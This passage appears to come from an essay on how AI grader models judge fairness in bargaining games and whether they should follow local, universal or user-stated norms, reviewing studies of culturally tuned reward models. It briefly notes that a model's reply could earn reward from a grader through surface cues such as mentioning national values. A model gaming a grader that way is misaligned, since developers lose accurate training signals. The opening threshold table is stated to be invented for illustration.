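The first run should use a prompt that doesn't name a country, since most graders get that kind of prompt. The developer then names countries in the prompt, and separately varies its language, to find out whether the grader can adapt. The thresholds below are made up.

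| Prompt | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No country | 40% | 34% |
| United States | 40% | 35% |
| Peru | 36% | 30% |

The threshold is 10 points lower for the Spanish prompt about Peru than for the English prompt about the United States. The full table shows that naming Peru instead of the United States accounts for only 4 or 5 of those points, and the switch to Spanish accounts for the other 5 or 6. Spanish lowers the threshold by 6 points even when the prompt names no country. A developer who compared only the first two prompts might mistake the whole difference for knowledge of Peru.

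Even the effect of naming a country needs checking against data from that country. Naming it may shift the grader's judgments in the wrong direction, or in the right direction but not far enough, since models' estimates of norms show compression. "Peru" is also a broad label that covers both the Machiguenga and the residents of Lima.

### Checking the trained agent

All of these measurements concern the grader's scores. To find out whether an agent adopts the grader's norm, the developer has to train one on those scores and give it the same fixed offers before and after training. In the ultimatum games by Kwon and colleagues, the trained agents' accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the grader's rewards. But those agents started with no habits and made a single decision. A language model already has bargaining tendencies, and developers usually limit how much training can change it.

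Training a second agent makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose the developer trains two copies of a model with the same settings, one with a grader whose threshold is 20 percent and the other with a grader whose threshold is 40 percent. If the first copy then accepts an offer of 30 percent and the second rejects it, the graders caused the difference. If both copies have the same threshold after training, something else in the training or the original model determined that threshold.

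The offers during training matter too. If counterparts always offered 45 or more, both graders would reward acceptance every time. The two agents would then behave alike in training, and the developer would have no evidence of what either had learned to do with an offer of 30.

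## Whether a grader should follow local fairness norms

A developer may find that a grader's rejection threshold is 40 percent in a place where people readily accept offers of 25 percent. The developer still has to decide whether the grader should change, because the measurement only shows that the two differ.

### Why a common practice may not be right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three views. Descriptive relativism is the view that societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements. Metaethical relativism is the view that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. The third view is that we should tolerate people whose moral judgments we reject. Most philosophers think neither kind of relativism implies it.

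The economic games bear only on descriptive relativism, and even there the evidence is indirect, because the games mostly recorded what people did, not what they approved of. Differences in practice can also hide agreement about values, since societies may apply the same values differently under different conditions (Wong 1998, *Descriptive relativism*). Henrich's account of why larger communities punish more fits this idea, because a camp and a town may both want to discourage stinginess. Relativists reply that different conditions can't explain every disagreement, such as the one over eating animals.

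A grader's default standard needs a justification too. If a model approves of equal splits because its training text often praises them, its approval reflects what the writers of that text tend to say, which describes some people's behavior but doesn't justify the standard. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that there is currently no list of values on which even moral philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars would all agree, though it doesn't conclude that all values are equally good. Its more basic objection is that standard training doesn't use principled moral criteria at all. A developer therefore needs to justify the threshold whether they keep it at 40 or lower it to 25.

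### One standard for everyone

A single standard can protect people from practices that are common around them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, give the example of bribery. Where informal payments are a normal way to get things done, an AI that followed local preferences would help people arrange them and so help sustain the corrupt system. Kazeev and Phan want all AI systems to meet a "non-negotiable floor" of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) makes a related case that human rights could serve as a standard across cultures.

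Critics answer that such standards are also local. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. Kazeev and Phan respond that their minimum standard reflects what people want from AI on reflection, even if people reward flattery in the moment.

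That response is fairly convincing for honesty, but it doesn't help with a stingy offer, because a proposer can offer 10 out of 100 honestly and legally. Kazeev and Phan themselves allow variation in conventions and in "legitimate value tradeoffs" that respect the floor, and the choice between 25 and 40 percent seems to fall within that variation. To fix that number for everyone, a developer would need a much fuller moral doctrine. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), building AI on a single doctrine would impose its values on people who don't share them.

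### The norm of the place where the agent acts

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) proposes that AI learn norms by observing the people around it instead of following a universal code written by hand. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) gives a philosophical reason for letting norms vary between communities. It rejects the assumption that rational people's values would eventually converge, and borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large, many-colored quilt.

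According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that communities construct the available types of action differently, so moralities can have only local validity. Offering someone 60 percent may be plain generosity in Los Angeles, but among the Au it may also be a claim on the recipient's future support. A grader given only the percentage would treat these two different actions as the same. In practice, an agent also loses deals when its threshold doesn't fit local norms.

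Neither agent relativism nor appraiser relativism directly implies that a grader should use the fairness norm of the place where an AI agent is bargaining. Under *appraiser relativism*, the more common form, judges apply their own standards, so an appraiser relativist could defend a developer who applies the developer's own norm everywhere. Under *agent relativism*, judges apply the standards of whoever is being judged. An agent relativist would therefore look for the standards of the AI agent's society, but the AI agent has no society.

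Customs are also hard to distinguish from abuses by observation, because people regularly do both. When local norms conflict, relativism doesn't provide a way to decide between them, a common criticism that *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) repeats.

### The norm the user states

Kwon and colleagues let each user set the standard, which avoids guessing it from the user's country. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates this approach with "user sovereignty". Technically it resembles following a local norm, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both as *steerable pluralism*, in which developers steer a model toward a particular perspective. But a country's average is not a standard its residents chose, unlike a user's request for at least 60 percent.

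The counterpart hasn't chosen the user's standard either. If the agent refuses an equal split on the user's behalf, both sides lose the deal. A grader can reasonably reward an agent for bargaining as hard as its user asked, but calling the resulting score a measure of fairness would be misleading. A developer could keep two scores, one for serving the user and one for treating the counterpart acceptably, but the second would still need a standard from somewhere else.

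### Several norms and an accountable choice

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes *Overton pluralism*, in which a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. Such a grader might report that refusing an offer of 30 fits a 40 percent norm and violates a 20 percent norm. A named person could then choose between the norms and take responsibility for the choice. Such reporting seems feasible, since *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives.

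But training needs a single number. Suppose the developer averages the two verdicts, giving weight *w* to the 40 percent norm and 1 − *w* to the 20 percent norm. Refusing the 30 then earns *w* on average, and accepting it earns 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.51, training pushes the agent toward always refusing, so for this offer the average applies the 40 percent norm and ignores the 20 percent norm instead of compromising between them.

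Before training starts, someone has to choose which fairness norm the grader will apply, because nobody can review thousands of episodes one by one. The advantage of this position is that the choice is on record, so a seller who disagrees with a written threshold of 40 percent can see the rule and knows whom to ask about it. Someone also has to decide which norms are reasonable enough to report, and that decision should be on record too.

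These positions can be combined. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a universal threshold that excludes impermissible moral positions but allows local norms compatible with it. Where the threshold allows more than one norm, a recorded choice informed by local evidence could settle which one the grader applies.

### Three hard cases

#### Punishing generous contributors

Antisocial punishment was common among students in Muscat and Athens, but without evidence that people there approve of it, a grader can't use local norms to decide how to grade it. The minimum standard that Kazeev and Phan propose doesn't help either, because the punisher neither lies nor breaks a law.

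A better reason to mark down the punishment of generous players in every society is that it harms the group. It destroys money and gives generous players a reason to contribute less, which shrinks the fund for everyone, including the punisher. People can accept this argument whatever their society thinks of generosity, but it depends on the facts of the case. If a large contribution gave the contributor a claim on the others, as large gifts do among the Au and Gnau, punishing it might be self-defense.

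#### A negotiation between two societies

Suppose people in society A accept any share of at least 20 percent, and people in society B accept any share of at least 40 percent. A buyer from A and a seller from B negotiate online over how to split 100 units, so no single place's norm could apply. If the buyer's agent follows A's norm and offers 25, the seller refuses and both get nothing. A grader that used only A's norm would still approve of the offer.

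Both sides would accept any deal that gives the buyer between 20 and 60 units. The midpoint of that range gives the buyer 40 and the seller 60, so a grader that rewarded the midpoint would favor the society with the stricter norm. An equal split is also within the range, and it doesn't reward either side for being strict. This argument for equal splits doesn't depend on how often they appear in training data, but it is weaker when one side did more of the work, because meritocrats and egalitarians would disagree about whether an equal split is fair.

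#### A country whose regions disagree

Suppose that people in the north of a country accept offers as low as 20 percent, while people in the south insist on at least 40. A grader that used the national average of 30 as its minimum would approve of refusing 25 percent, which northerners accept, and of accepting 35 percent, which southerners refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists neglect of diversity within a culture as one objection to relativism.

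Regional norms would help in this example, but the same problem can recur within each region, since most of the measured variation in punishment was within populations. A developer who kept dividing populations into smaller groups would end up with individuals, and the grader would then be applying the norm the user states. The reasoning about two societies also applies to a deal between a northerner and a southerner.

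### What people expect from an AI that acts for them

All four positions use norms that people apply to each other, but people may want something different from a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this in two experiments, published in January 2026, using Krupka and Weber's method. The American ratings of refusals came from the second experiment. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 whole-pound ways to divide £10 in the dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and half read that a person had delegated it to a language model.

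Both groups rated the equal split as most appropriate, but they rated most of the model's divisions lower. Neighboring answers on the rating scale are 0.67 apart.

| Amount given to the recipient | Model's rating minus person's rating |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be ungenerous when it alone decides. But the model's ratings fell almost as much for an equal split as for giving £4, so part of the effect may be a general dislike of delegating the decision. The differences are also small, less than a third of the distance between adjacent answers on the scale.

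The American participants' stronger approval of refusing a model's offers above half was similarly small, at 0.12 to 0.17 points. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model represents. Yet the British participants did not rate a model significantly lower for giving away £8 or more. The two experiments used different games in different countries, and either difference could explain the contrast.

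These results suggest that a grader can apply the human standard for refusing an offer to an agent, at least in the United States, where participants accepted a model's refusals about as readily as a person's. The standard for making offers may need to change. Both samples came from rich Western countries, so a developer who wanted to follow local norms elsewhere would have to ask people there about machines specifically.

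### Trials of four remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to make models follow the norms of particular countries or find agreement between them. None of the four methods below was tested on dividing money, so they are better evidence about the techniques than about fairness.

#### Reward models for single countries

Naming a group in the prompt barely moved the reward models that Elle tested. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, retrain the reward model instead. They used the choices of PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. For each country, they first keep only the pairs of responses where an existing "global" reward model disagrees with the participant. They then give each pair a weight:

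$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

Here *r* is the global model's score and *β* controls how quickly the weight falls. The table shows how often the resulting models predicted the choices of other participants from the same country, averaged over the seven countries (random guessing would be right half the time).

| Training | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
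|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's choices | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only choices that differ from the global model | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| All choices, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Differing choices, weighted and tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The full method improved on ordinary training by about one point for the older model and did slightly worse for the newer one. On survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA, the average match rose from 83.0 to 89.7 percent, but Oh and colleagues ran that test only for four countries where the method had already worked well.

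The third row shows the risk of stereotyping. A model that learned only what sets a country apart predicted its people's choices worse than a coin toss would, because people in different countries share many preferences. The weights reduce this problem, but they also make the method learn least from the strongest disagreements with the global model, which could include the fairness norms a developer most wants to capture. If the global model scores refusing an offer of 30 three points above accepting it, and people in some country prefer accepting, their choice gets a weight of only 0.05 when *β* is 1. A disagreement of 0.2 points gets a weight of 0.82.

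This trial tested the models against real people's choices, but all the conversations were in English and some countries had few participants. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating countries as uniform can hide minorities and encourage essentialist views of culture.

#### Survey majorities as rewards

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into norms for a grader. They selected 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries' most common answers differ, and rewrote each country's answer as a statement of that country's values. GPT-4o-mini then graded a small Qwen model's replies, giving 1 for supporting a relevant norm, −1 for contradicting one and 0 for neither.

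The researchers trained one model for nine countries, including Iraq, Brazil and Germany. Its average match with the survey rose from 72.5 to 82.8 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for a model that imitated example answers. But the norms came from the same survey, so this mostly shows that the training worked as intended. GPT-4o graded the longer answers, but people checked its grading on only 101 replies, all against Chinese norms, and agreed with it 81 percent of the time.

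The design treats the most common answer as the norm, and so moves from "people here do this" to "this is right". One of the paper's examples shows the risk. A user asks whether someone who has completely cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answers yes and cites the importance of family in Iraqi culture, while the model trained by imitation discusses the user's conflict. Zhao and colleagues count the first answer as better, but an Iraqi who has left their family might disagree. The first answer could also earn its reward partly by mentioning Iraqi values, the kind of surface cue that misled weaker graders in the CARB audit by Zhang and colleagues.

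Developers could ask people directly instead of inferring their views from a survey. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues collected 31,700 responses to culturally specific questions, along with human judgments, and found that a modest amount of good data from native speakers improved models' cultural awareness.

#### Personas that disagree

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's answers for each country without changing the model. The method uses four personas per country, written from survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus a national aggregate. The model answers each question as all four, and the method averages the answers. It then adds a small correction, which shrinks when repeated calculations disagree, and pulls each answer toward earlier answers for the same country.

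The researchers tested this on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and compared the results with the judgments of people in 20 countries. The distance between the models' preferences and people's fell by 10 to 24 percent for six models and by 3 percent for the smallest.

Little of this improvement seems to come from knowledge of the country. When the researchers gave one 7-billion-parameter model the profile of a random or very different country, its error rose by at most 0.003, while the method's total improvement for that model was about 0.09. Less extreme answers score better on this measure, and averaging makes answers less extreme whichever country the personas come from. Removing the correction based on disagreement slightly improved the average results for all seven models.

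Dao-Sy and colleagues describe the personas as statistical aggregates that could stereotype people if anyone treated the personas as individuals, and they say a system should never infer a person's values from nationality. They also write that "alignment is not legitimacy", because matching a majority doesn't show that the majority should decide. They suggest treating strong disagreement among the personas as a reason to abstain or ask someone else, which would suit a grader that reports several norms.

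#### Negotiated agreement between cultures

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed disagreements between two societies. They trained eight models, each on survey answers from a single country, such as Iraq, the United States, China or Denmark. Pairs of these models then negotiated over 457 contentious topics. Each model earned points for staying close to its original position, moving close to the other's position and avoiding repetition. The negotiation ended when neither model could improve its score with a new proposal.

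In ordinary debates between the same models, the agreements drifted toward the American position, while the negotiated agreements stayed closer to the midpoint between the two sides. The negotiated agreements also scored 84 percent on a measure of mutual acceptance, compared with about 40 percent for the two simpler methods. But that measure depends on how predictable each model's wording is to the other, and no people from the eight countries judged whether the agreements were acceptable. Each model also stands for a whole country, so minorities within that country are not represented separately in the negotiation.

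A balanced procedure can also produce an agreement that one should reject. In the paper's main example, an English-speaking and an African-Islamic model agreed to prioritize respect for sovereignty over human rights. Kazeev and Phan warn more generally that if the parties hold values that violate the floor, negotiation can lead them to endorse those values.
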